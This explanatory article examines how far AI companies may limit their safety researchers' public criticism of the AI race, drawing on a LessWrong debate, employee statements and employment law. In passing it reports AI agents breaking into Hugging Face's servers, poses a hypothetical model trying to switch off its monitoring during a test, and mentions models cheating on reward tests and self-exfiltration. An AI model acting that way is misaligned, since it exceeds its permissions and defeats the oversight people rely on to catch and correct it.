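# Employer limits on AI safety researchers' public criticism of the AI industry

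## Background: safety researchers inside AI companies and what they say in public

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ safety researchers to find and reduce the dangers in those systems. Some of these researchers think the whole industry, including the company that employs them (the host company), is developing AI faster than anyone can make it safe, and a number have said so in public. Researchers and employers disagree about how far the host company may limit such speech, and researchers also disagree among themselves. The dispute reached the news in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while the researchers said it was for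 putting safety first.

### What safety researchers do and why companies hire them

Safety researchers' daily work looks much like other machine-learning research. Some test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Others work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, or on ways of monitoring a running system for bad behaviour. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team in mechanistic interpretability. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast, describes this field as the attempt to figure out why AI models do what they do. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team takes "mysterious black boxes that can do magical things" and tries to understand what is happening inside.

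According to a hiring notice on Nanda's page at LessWrong, a public discussion forum, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team aims to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.) Some safety work is also ordinary product work, such as training a model not to flatter its users or cheat on the tests that determine its reward. Many of the people who do this work rarely think about extinction, so the job title alone is a poor guide to what someone believes about the danger.

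Alignment research began in independent institutes and a few university groups, then moved into industry largely because of money and access, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the developer can study the inside of a closed model. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best systems, though some company employees report hardly more access than academics have.

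The most obvious reason for AI companies to hire safety researchers is that a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. Safety researchers also help with recruitment and retention, because a serious safety team gives worried engineers a reason to stay. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

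A less flattering explanation is public relations. Transformer accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", which means warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then offering their safety research as the reason to let them, rather than someone worse, build it quickly. The related charge of alignmentwashing is that a company uses the presence of safety researchers to make dangerous development look responsible. Evidence that the research is good does not disprove this charge, because a team can do useful work and still make the company look responsible. But the team has this effect only if its researchers appear reasonably content with what the company is doing.

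### Why outsiders listen to them

Safety researchers at AI companies can sometimes examine a model before its release and read the internal debate about whether to release it, which journalists, legislators and the public cannot do. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said that insiders speaking up is often "the only way that people find out about the harms and potential harms".

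Safety researchers may also give up a very good salary to make their warnings. This makes it harder for a cynic to dismiss them as advertising for a powerful product than when a chief executive calls AI dangerous. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) lists several researchers who gave up such salaries. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2026), Coxon also asked the people still inside whether they should keep their heads down because the technology is coming anyway, or use the moment to call for different conditions.

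The weight this testimony deserves depends on its subject. A safety researcher is an excellent witness to what a model did in a test and how managers reacted. But claims about whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would kill everyone, or whether governments could enforce a treaty against it, are forecasts, and colleagues with the same access often disagree about them. People who join safety teams also tend to be worried before they arrive. Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff share offices, friends and homes, and in which groupthink is an obvious hazard. It also notes that most American adults trust scientists to act in the public interest, but that AI safety researchers have largely bypassed the peer review and credentialing that helped earn that trust. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over a Pentagon contract,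 told NDTV that being famous does not make someone right about AI risk. He was speaking of a well-known sceptic, but the same caution applies to people who are alarmed.

AI companies themselves warn of catastrophe. NDTV counts 94 pages of warnings, including warnings of an existential threat, in the 335-page prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. A researcher who says only that AI might be catastrophic is therefore repeating something close to the company line. Friction is more likely when the researcher also says what should happen next.

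### Slowdown, pause and ban

People who want AI development to go differently ask for quite different things, which press coverage often treats as the same. A slowdown lowers the pace of the work without stopping it. A pause halts some defined part of the work until a set date or until some condition is met. A ban forbids building a certain kind of system. A ban with conditions for lifting it can look a lot like a long pause, but a pause with an end date expires unless someone extends it, while a ban stays in force until someone makes the case for ending it.

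The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, has organised open letters for two of these. In March 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the second letter had over 50,000 signatories.

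The best-known statement from inside the industry is milder than either. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. By the next day there were 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so someone could sign while believing that the present speed is fine. The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees can safely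 criticise that speed, because the request that companies tolerated, and even joined, committed them to very little.

Some signatories made stronger statements under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

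Gao's word "coordinate" matters because each of these measures can apply to one company or to all of them. Axios also reports that OpenAI paused its own model training, independently of other companies, after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July 2026. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the leading companies to agree on a common pace, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Turner told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own, and he also thinks that the United States and China will have to coordinate. A researcher can call for every company to stop together without asking their employer to stop alone, and may see no point in the employer doing so.

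### Employment at will and the First Amendment

Many of these researchers work in the United States, where private employment is at will by default in every state except Montana. Either side may end the job at any time, with or without notice, for any reason or none. An employer and employee can agree on something else, such as a fixed term or dismissal only for cause. Legislatures and courts have also made exceptions. For instance, an employer may not dismiss someone because of race or religion, or in retaliation for certain reports of lawbreaking.

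Under at-will employment, an AI company can dismiss a researcher over a public remark without having to prove that the remark was false, did damage or broke a rule. If the dismissal goes to court, the researcher usually has to show that the company acted for a reason the law forbids. Having said that AI development should stop is not one of the standard forbidden reasons, though some states' laws on political activity might cover it. The company is just as free to impose lesser penalties, such as taking the researcher off a project.

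The First Amendment also does not protect researchers from discipline by a private AI company, because it restrains only the government. A scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, who tells a reporter that the AI race is reckless has a constitutional argument against being fired for it. Since *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts have weighed a public employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the agency's interest in getting its work done. The same scientist would not have this argument after moving to OpenAI and repeating the statement. A researcher who accuses an AI company of violating free speech is therefore usually making a moral claim about how the company ought to behave.

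Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain does not have at-will employment. Once employees in Britain have worked for a qualifying period, their employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them and must follow a fair procedure.

### The post of September 2025

Because so little law applies, what a researcher can safely say depends heavily on company policy and on what colleagues and friends will tolerate. In September 2025, Samuel Buteau, under the pen name Ishual, and Mateusz Bagiński tried to change those expectations with *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Bagiński, 2025), which they posted on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers discuss their work. They wrote for people who had joined AI companies hoping to reduce existential risk, who thought the race between those companies was unacceptably dangerous, and who would prefer a ban to the current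 path.

They asked researchers who would prefer a ban to say so publicly, in words that outsiders can understand. They asked those with some influence inside a company to press it to let employees speak this way without official retaliation, and to make any refusal public. They asked everyone else in the community that worries about existential risk to praise those who join AI companies and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet.

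Ishual and Bagiński held that speaking out could take little effort. A comment under the post, a remark on a podcast, or support for somebody else's prominent statement would be enough. But they did not count a researcher as having spoken out if colleagues could not tell whether he or she would prefer a ban to racing. They did not ask anyone to resign or to stop helping their employer compete. A researcher could say, in effect, that everyone should stop together and that he or she would try to win until then. They compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States did not disarm alone but did signal that it wanted an agreement.

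The requests are meant to address a coordination problem. Many people may privately prefer a joint halt, yet each will keep racing if nobody knows that the others share the preference. If people state it publicly, politicians and rival companies can rely on it. Ishual and Bagiński also worried about how people are affected by staying silent, since working inside a company can gradually reshape someone's views to suit the company.

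The request about reputation drew the sharpest objections. One respondent called it a threat by proxy. Another predicted that such a norm would pressure people into making statements stronger than their real views. A co-author replied that the aim had never been to make anyone endorse a position they did not hold, and that declining to admire someone is not a threat. That is true, but the field is small and reputation affects who gets hired and funded, so general suspicion could still do serious harm to a quiet researcher's career.

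Several AI company employees accepted the invitation to state their views, which were too varied to fit a single label. One, at OpenAI, opposed any general pause or ban on AI, partly because computing hardware would accumulate and allow a sudden leap when the restriction ended, but would gladly support a preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought, with about 70 per cent confidence, that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the status quo, and would probably prefer a controlled slowdown by a factor of five to ten to either. A third respondent had signed the 2023 pause letter but had come to think it premature, reasoning that an early call can use up political will that a later pause would need.

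The longest exchange was between Nanda and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied AI risk for about 25 years. Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues for an international halt. Nanda considered it normal for a company to want to control its public image, while Soares thought this subject called for an exception. They settled on a much smaller case than a campaign for a ban, in which a safety researcher goes on a podcast to talk about technical work and mentions in passing that the race is reckless and that stopping would be better. They asked whether the employer may respond by dismissing the researcher, refusing permission for further interviews or reducing the researcher's influence at work, and whether the researcher should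 stay if it does.

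## Brief statements, sustained criticism and the cases in between

### The aside and the campaign

Nanda and Soares began their exchange with different researchers in mind. Nanda could imagine a company firing someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to voice inflammatory opinions that gave the company bad publicity. He wrote that such a person would "basically be running an advocacy campaign on the side", but he was not confident that the company would fire even them. Soares was thinking of a guest on a technical podcast who says, "almost as an aside, in a friendly tone", that stopping would be better.

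Soares accepted that a host company could reasonably be annoyed if its researchers went on many podcasts to talk for two hours about how sick the whole industry is. The two of them therefore roughly agreed about sustained criticism, meaning repeated or lengthy public attacks on the AI industry that amount to a campaign. They disagreed about brief statements, meaning passing remarks of a sentence or two that AI development is too dangerous at its present pace and should slow or stop.

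But Soares also wanted researchers to make a habit of the aside. He compared it to "Carthago delenda est" ("Carthage must be destroyed"), which the Roman senator Cato the Elder supposedly said at the end of every speech, whatever its subject. Each mention was only a few words long, but Cato was plainly campaigning for a war. Similarly, if a researcher ended every interview with the same friendly sentence, no single interview would contain a long attack, but after ten of them the company's press office could fairly call it a campaign.

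### Seven differences between statements

The length of a criticism is therefore separate from how often it is repeated. The two cases Soares describes also differ in target, content, channel, the capacity in which the researcher speaks, and possibly the use of non-public information.

A two-hour attack gives journalists more material than one sentence does, but perhaps not much more. Nanda thinks press offices fear hit pieces with headlines like "safety researcher at company A said B". One sentence at the end of a friendly hour on interpretability is enough for that headline, which won't convey the friendly tone. He mentioned jargon as one defence, such as saying "self exfiltration" for a model escaping the data centre. Jargon makes a remark harder to turn into a headline, but also harder for the public to understand, which doesn't help researchers who are speaking to inform them.

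Repetition matters to the employer because it shows that the researcher has chosen to criticise, whereas a single remark can be an honest answer to an unexpected question. Nanda guessed that a single remark might bring only a warning. Soares wanted repetition because he thought that most people who follow alignment podcasts hear a lot of cheerful optimism and none of the horror, and so conclude that the scientists have things under control. One frank remark on one programme will not correct that impression for people who listen to other programmes.

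A statement can target the industry or the host company, but condemning the industry also condemns the host company by implication. Soares prefers wording that makes this explicit, in which the speaker asks the world to shut down everyone "including us". Buteau, who co-wrote the September 2025 post, argued that such a statement is more loyal than ordinary internal lobbying, because the speaker asks every company to do what a lobbyist asks the employer to do alone. He included a dialogue condensed from many private conversations with friends at AI companies, in which the friend accepts the logic but still refuses to speak because "the vibes are all wrong" and colleagues would react badly. The dialogue is Buteau's reconstruction, so it is weak evidence of how colleagues behave, but it suggests that some researchers expect to be judged on how a statement feels to the people around them.

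Differences in content are easier to miss. A researcher can give a risk estimate (AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone), state a preference (it would be better if all the companies stopped) or make a policy demand (governments should ban this now). None of these follows from another. Someone with a high estimate may want their own company to race because they think its rivals are more careless. One commenter under the post supported a ban without having a very high estimate, saying the risk did not need to be very high "to be Too High".

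Another commenter thought that experts should say clearly that there is a catastrophic risk, but not that development should pause. Somebody replied that politicians could interpret a bare warning as a request for more research money, or as an argument for beating less careful rivals. The same person had heard that some politicians, when told about extinction risk, ask whether the experts support stopping. Soares reported similar reactions from several elected officials. Neither named the officials, so it is hard to know how common the reaction is. The question is a natural one, though, and experts who give only a risk estimate leave it unanswered.

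Nanda thought the channel mattered a lot. He considered giving an interview without permission much more serious than posting a provocative tweet that goes viral, even if more people see the tweet. If he is right, companies care about controlling their official appearances at least as much as about the size of the audience. At the private end of the range, a comment in a company-wide chat channel may be more visible to colleagues than anything on a public forum, but outsiders learn nothing from it.

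A closely related question is whether the researcher appears for the company. A guest whom the press office has cleared in some sense represents the company, while someone posting from a personal account at the weekend does not. The distinction is blurred because the public listens to these researchers largely because of where they work. A researcher who hides the employer's name to avoid embarrassing the company therefore also loses most of the reason for speaking.

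Finally, statements differ in whether they use non-public information. Anyone who reads the news can argue that the AI race is reckless, but reporting that an unreleased model failed a particular test requires inside knowledge. Many statements fall between these. For example, a researcher who has seen confidential plans and says "I am not reassured" is implicitly reporting on those plans, but discloses nothing a competitor could use.

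### What serving employees have said

Leo Gao, whom The Next Web describes as a safety researcher at OpenAI, left a one-sentence comment under the post. He wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad and I wish we could coordinate to not do that". He added that he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit about this". The comment is aimed at the whole industry and contains no company information, and he posted it on a forum without a press office arranging it. It expresses a preference, but people later disputed how strong that preference was.

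The Anthropic employee who favoured a worldwide moratorium went further in the same discussion, calling the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and saying that a sane civilisation would not permit it. The employee was not a safety researcher in the strict sense and qualified the statement heavily. They were much more pessimistic about a moratorium that left out hardware improvements and research into better algorithms. They also worried about a backlash if ordinary voters hated a moratorium, so they were not campaigning for one in 2025. The employee regularly said such things inside Anthropic without feeling that it hurt them socially, but did not expect this to be true at other companies.

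In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X to Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was not clear one was coming. Fortune counted him as one of two current Anthropic employees who publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon had said.

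Hubinger did not confirm everything Coxon said. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but Hubinger's figure covers a period that runs well into the 2030s. His few sentences still go further than Soares's aside, because he wrote "we", speaking for colleagues as well as himself, and assessed his own employer's readiness for the thing it is trying to build. He did not say in these remarks that anyone should stop building it.

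Mikita Balesni's post on X was similar in content but began "I am at OpenAI". In the version reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, it said that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Balesni also made a technical policy demand, that the industry avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numerical states that people cannot read, instead of in written steps that they can check. Balesni thought that avoiding neuralese was among the most useful things companies could do about the risk, but that it was not enough.

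Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does." He added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. The complaint doesn't mention the danger or pace of AI, so it is not a brief statement in the sense used here. It contains no estimate, request or disclosure. But it is the only one of the five that is entirely about the employer, and an ordinary company might well find it the most irritating. The follow-up complicates this, since a company gets some credit for letting its staff complain in public.

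Two employees gave numbers for human extinction without asking for a halt in the same statement, and the two who said that stopping or coordinating would be better gave no extinction figure. The sample is small and unsystematic, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to write anything. Still, a company's tolerance of a frightening extinction estimate is poor evidence that it would tolerate an employee saying "we should stop". All five statements appeared on a forum or on X, so none of them shows how a company would react to the same words at the end of an interview it had approved.

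### The dispute over Gao's wording

Gao's comment on the post was popular, and Nanda said he agreed with it. This puzzled another participant, because Nanda had just said that he disagreed with the post and would not do what it asked. The participant couldn't see what Nanda still disagreed with if he accepted Gao's comment and readers were thanking Gao for doing exactly what the post had requested.

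Nanda answered that the sentence was much weaker than people took it to be. He read it to mean that if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, it would be nice if everybody could coordinate not to race towards it. He thought people with very different politics could accept this, including someone who expects the safety problem to be solved in time, someone who strongly opposes any government ban, and someone who thinks in practice the companies should do nothing but race. He stressed that he was describing the sentence and that Gao's actual views were stronger.

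Another commenter focused on the word "before". Under a post about a ban, the commenter argued, saying that companies are racing before they know how to do it safely implies that they do not know how now, that they should not be racing now, and that the speaker would support stopping even if it required substantial sacrifices. The commenter added that if the sentence did not mean this, it was too weak to mean anything.

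Nanda granted the first of these claims. He thought Gao believed the second and had partly implied it, but that the sentence would also fit someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment by the time AGI arrives, and so would continue until then and stop only if necessary. On substantial cost, he thought "I wish" sidestepped the real disagreement, which for him was whether a ban would work at all. The cost also depends on the length of the halt, which Gao's sentence doesn't specify. A pause of 6 to 12 months at the right moment might not be very expensive, but one that lasted at least 20 years and might still fail would be.

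Nanda has the stronger reading of the literal words. Another respondent in the same discussion agreed with Gao but doubted that pushing for a pause now was wise, so at least one sympathetic reader did not take the sentence as a call for a ban. But people rarely interpret a sentence by its literal content alone. Readers who knew that Gao had been outspoken about this for some time, and who saw where he had chosen to comment, had good reason to read more into it. A journalist or legislator who saw only the sentence would not have that context.

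One of the post's co-authors called Gao's statement "quite good without being all we wanted" and outlined a stronger one. The speaker would say that coordinating to stop the race would be better than continuing, even through a ban whose details they would not have chosen. They would also say that they would support such coordination and that human extinction is a real threat without it. They could add that their current work is meant to improve matters if no agreement is reached.

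Hedging of this kind is useful to an employee because a manager can treat "I wish we could coordinate" as a pleasant thought about an ideal world, while worried colleagues hear support. But it also makes the statement less effective, since outsiders cannot tell whether the speaker would back a real proposal. The employer's tolerance is hard to interpret too, because a company that tolerates a wish may not accept a demand. By July 2026, in the statement that Axios quoted, Gao had replaced "I wish" with "must", which makes it a demand, though for a slowdown and not a halt.

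### Six test cases

A fixed wording makes it easier to compare employers' rules without this ambiguity. Suppose a safety researcher says, "I think this race is reckless, and I would rather every company stopped, including mine." The researcher believes it, and the company disagrees. The researcher uses exactly this sentence in the first, second and fifth cases below, and the other three change the form or content.

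1. The researcher says the sentence at the end of an approved technical podcast. The company agreed to the interview so that the researcher could explain a paper, and the researcher spent the previous hour doing so.
2. The researcher posts the same sentence on a personal account. Nobody at the company cleared the post, but the profile names the employer.
3. The researcher signs an open letter that asks for a halt, and gives the company's name beside the signature. Somebody else wrote the text.
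4. The researcher gives a series of long interviews condemning the industry. They are honest, contain nothing confidential and take place outside working hours.
5. The researcher repeats the single sentence on another podcast after receiving a written instruction to stop.
6. The researcher publishes a warning that rests on unpublished company information, for example that an unreleased model tried to switch off its monitoring during a test and that managers plan to release it anyway.

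The open letter in the third case has to be one that the employer dislikes. "Pacing the Frontier" does not qualify, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape its language, which Fortune (2026) found "notably careful and slightly vague". A signatory can still say something sharper in their own words. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI explained on X that she had signed because it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. She guessed that the signatories, 1,386 by then, made up roughly 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of the leading AI companies. With so many signatories, it is harder for an employer to single out one person for signing, but the employer can still single them out for what they add.

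In the fifth case, the words are as mild as they were the first time, but the company can now say that it is punishing a refusal to follow instructions rather than an opinion. Nanda regards this as quite different from being fired for one's beliefs. Whether it is different depends on whether the company was justified in giving the instruction, because otherwise an employer could turn any opinion into misconduct by forbidding it first.

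These cases are not ordered by severity. The warning in the sixth case might be one calm paragraph and still harm the company more than all the interviews in the fourth. It might also be the statement the public most needs to hear. One person can be involved in several cases at once. Balesni and Korbak are two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Their public posts most resemble the second case, but the company's stated reason for dismissing them is closer to the sixth.

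## What a company may reasonably ask of its researchers

Nanda defends limits on interviews as ordinary corporate practice. He argues that any large, somewhat risk-averse company would set such limits on any awkward subject, so a researcher learns very little from them about whether the company is careless with AI. He made the argument piecemeal, in reply to Soares's objections, and some of its premises are much stronger than others.

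### The case for restriction

Nanda thinks listeners should always assume that someone who works for a large company is not fully speaking their mind when talking to a journalist or on a podcast. In most industries he would call this restraint "general professional responsibility". If the audience treats a researcher as the company's voice, the company has a legitimate interest in what the researcher says, but the researcher can correct that impression in two seconds by saying "this is my own view". The company can ask for more when it arranged the interview. It has provided its name and the researcher's time so that listeners can hear about a paper, and it can fairly object if the researcher spends two hours on what is wrong with the industry instead, though a half-minute remark would take almost no time away from the paper.

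Companies also want to choose their own words. Nanda expects that even a company that had decided to sound the alarm loudly would pick its messaging carefully and use official channels. Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025) profiled Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees 15 people handling Google DeepMind's external communications on subjects including AGI, responsibility and policy. She said that overselling the technology does nobody any good and that her team takes care to understand both the risks and the benefits. A press office with that aim can't easily complain when a researcher mentions a risk, though it can complain when one acts as a second spokesperson, which is roughly what a campaign involves. Beyond that, the company still has to show that a particular sentence does some damage, because every unscripted sentence weakens its control of the message a little and it can't reasonably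 forbid them all.

Nanda was concerned about both hostile headlines and the damage that could follow inside the company. He doubted that a company would fire anyone for a passing remark, since that could make the person a martyr. He worried more that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and would then be harder to persuade when someone else on the team needed a decision. He thought this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of safety departures from OpenAI and what people perceived as an attempted coup there (presumably the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023).

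The harm that public criticism can do to the safety team is a good reason for a researcher to be careful, in brief statements as well as in campaigns, since one sentence can make a headline. It is a much worse reason for the company to have a rule. The team suffers because managers hold all of its members responsible for one colleague's opinion, and managers could stop doing that.

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind argued in the same discussion that reputational risk works by herd mentality, with almost everyone tracking everyone else's reaction and very few people acting on their own beliefs. If so, the reputational harm from a remark depends largely on how many people have already made a similar one. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, joined Hubinger in backing Coxon's warning within days. The following Monday, Bilal Chughtai, a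 research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all", according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Readers probably learned less from the fourth such headline than from the first.

Another defence of the rule is that it covers every contentious subject. Nanda said that his model of how companies treat interviews was general and not specific to AI safety. A company that allows one cause has to explain why it refuses the next, and most employers would rather not rank their employees' causes. A general rule also gives some protection against favouritism, but only if the company enforces it evenly. Suppose an employee on a technical podcast remarks, unprompted, that a pause would be a disaster because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. An OpenAI employee said something very like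 this under the September 2025 post. The remark is as contentious as Soares's aside and concerns the same policy. If the press office ignores it but warns an employee who makes a remark like Soares's, the company is objecting to a viewpoint. Neither Nanda nor Soares offered evidence about how evenly companies enforce their rules.

Even a rule that a company enforces evenly restricts some people more than others. An engineer who may not discuss tax policy in interviews can leave the subject to economists, but a safety researcher who may not discuss the danger of AI can't speak publicly about their own field. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* makes a similar complaint, accusing the makers of AI products of having "silenced the people who know them best".

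Finally, the defence depends on internal channels staying open. Nanda was more optimistic about internal persuasion than about public statements. His examples were a memo making the case for a halt and posts in popular company channels showing the most convincing examples of frightening AI behaviour. He pointed out that most safety researchers have no public profile and that their colleagues don't follow what they say outside the company. Soares agreed that an earnest and courageous attempt to change the internal culture was probably even better than speaking publicly, at least for a low-profile researcher.

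A company can give employees open channels for objections and still carry on regardless, which is its right. In an account published by Transformer, a former Google DeepMind employee described pointing out in an internal channel that the company had dropped its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was claiming that its principles had not changed. Many colleagues expressed disappointment, and the employee later quit over a Pentagon deal. This one case can't show that internal objections generally fail.

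Internal channels are also a poor fit for the brief statement. A memo might persuade Google to test a model for longer, but it can't get every company to stop, since that would take an agreement with rivals or an act of government. It is therefore reasonable to ask researchers to "raise it internally first" when they want to criticise their own company's conduct. The request makes much less sense when they want to say that the whole industry should slow down, because the people who could act on that are outside the company.

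### Why Soares thinks this subject is different

Soares agreed that a company would be right to feel annoyed if a researcher casually brought up a distantly related political opinion on every podcast. But he gave two reasons for treating warnings about the AI race differently.

Many of the most eminent people in the field say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, would only tell Fortune (2026) that her own figure was "not zero", but she added that it would be irresponsible not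 to talk about the risk. Google would therefore have some trouble telling a junior researcher that the subject is too inflammatory for podcasts.

But these people agree about the danger much more than about the remedy. A 10 per cent chance of extinction may persuade one expert to support a halt and another to want more safety research. The average expert is also less alarmed than the famous ones. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). That estimate is high enough to make the subject respectable, but it doesn't show that experts generally think the race is insane. Soares's appeal to eminent experts is therefore a stronger defence of a researcher who only estimates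 the risk than of one who also says that stopping would be preferable.

Soares's other reason was that companies use alignment research as "a primary motivating excuse" for letting incredibly risky work continue. He thought researchers should not lightly trade away the approval their presence implies. If they all resigned together and blamed the race, he said, policymakers would be much more likely to ask what was going on.

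Nanda doubted this. He replied that officials cannot easily tell alignment research from ordinary product work, so a company could pass its product staff off as a safety team, and most of those staff would not resign. He may well be right about the effect of a mass resignation, but Soares's point also holds without one. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to build safer ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that safety requires more powerful models. When a company makes its safety research part of its public case for going ahead, a safety researcher there is hardly changing the subject by saying whether that case is convincing. This supports the brief statement more directly than any argument about eminent scientists does, and it would support a longer reply if the company had made its case at length.

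Nanda's better reply was that these decisions fall to press officers, whose job is to advance the company's image while keeping risk low, not to judge whether a safety question matters enough to the world to justify an exception. More senior people could make an exception, but they are extremely busy and nobody takes a question to them without good reason. A researcher who wants to make the company safer mostly deals with the engineers who build the models, the security staff, the people who choose the company's policy positions and the executives who decide in a crisis. Their views are only loosely correlated with the press office's, so Nanda concluded that a strict media policy is weak evidence of whether the rest of the company would listen.

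Soares accepted that large companies are incoherent in this way. He would not be surprised if Google gave a researcher a warning out of bureaucratic habit, because nobody there had noticed that calling the AI race insane is different from complaining about the climate impact of data centres. He thought the researcher should treat the warning as an opportunity to push back, explain the difference and see whether the company changes its mind or "codifies its alignmentwashing practices". He expected senior managers to get involved if a good number of alignment researchers, including prominent ones, were seriously considering taking their work elsewhere.

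Nanda's account is a fairly good excuse for a first warning, but not for what happens after a senior manager has read the objection and kept the rule. By then the rule is company policy, not an accident of bureaucracy. But Soares's plan is demanding for the researcher, and works best for someone as well known as Nanda, with colleagues who would leave too. A junior employee who complains alone may get the same answer the press office gave, signed by an executive, and will have lost some goodwill.

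### Company heads on slowing down in 2026

Senior managers had far more reason to think about the question a year later. The weekend before Chughtai's post, Amodei published a long essay asking AI developers to slow their work on the most capable systems before people lost control of them. Altman and Musk endorsed it (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of work across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Neither promise obliges a company to slow down on its own.

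Pachocki had moved in the same direction a week earlier. He called racing towards AI that builds its own successors risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might apply to every company, as Nolan reported. Amodei and Pachocki were now asking for more than "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed in July and which asked only for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself.

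Other company heads disagreed. NDTV reported in October 2026 that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to move "full steam ahead". That summary is probably too simple for Zuckerberg. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, but pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models. He seems to object to a collective slowdown more than to caution by a single company. President Trump was blunter and called the AI industry's request for regulation a "hoax", Cyprus Mail reported.

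Whether a statement puts a researcher in conflict with their chief executive can therefore depend on where they work. "The industry should slow down" is a fair summary of Amodei's essay, so a researcher at Anthropic who said it would be agreeing with him, while a researcher at Meta would be openly criticizing their chief executive.

### Agreeing with the chief executive and contradicting him

An employee can embarrass a company even by repeating its chief executive's opinion. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing, although the odds of extinction he gave were in the same range as figures industry leaders had given for years. Anthropic might reasonably want to choose who admits that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and when.

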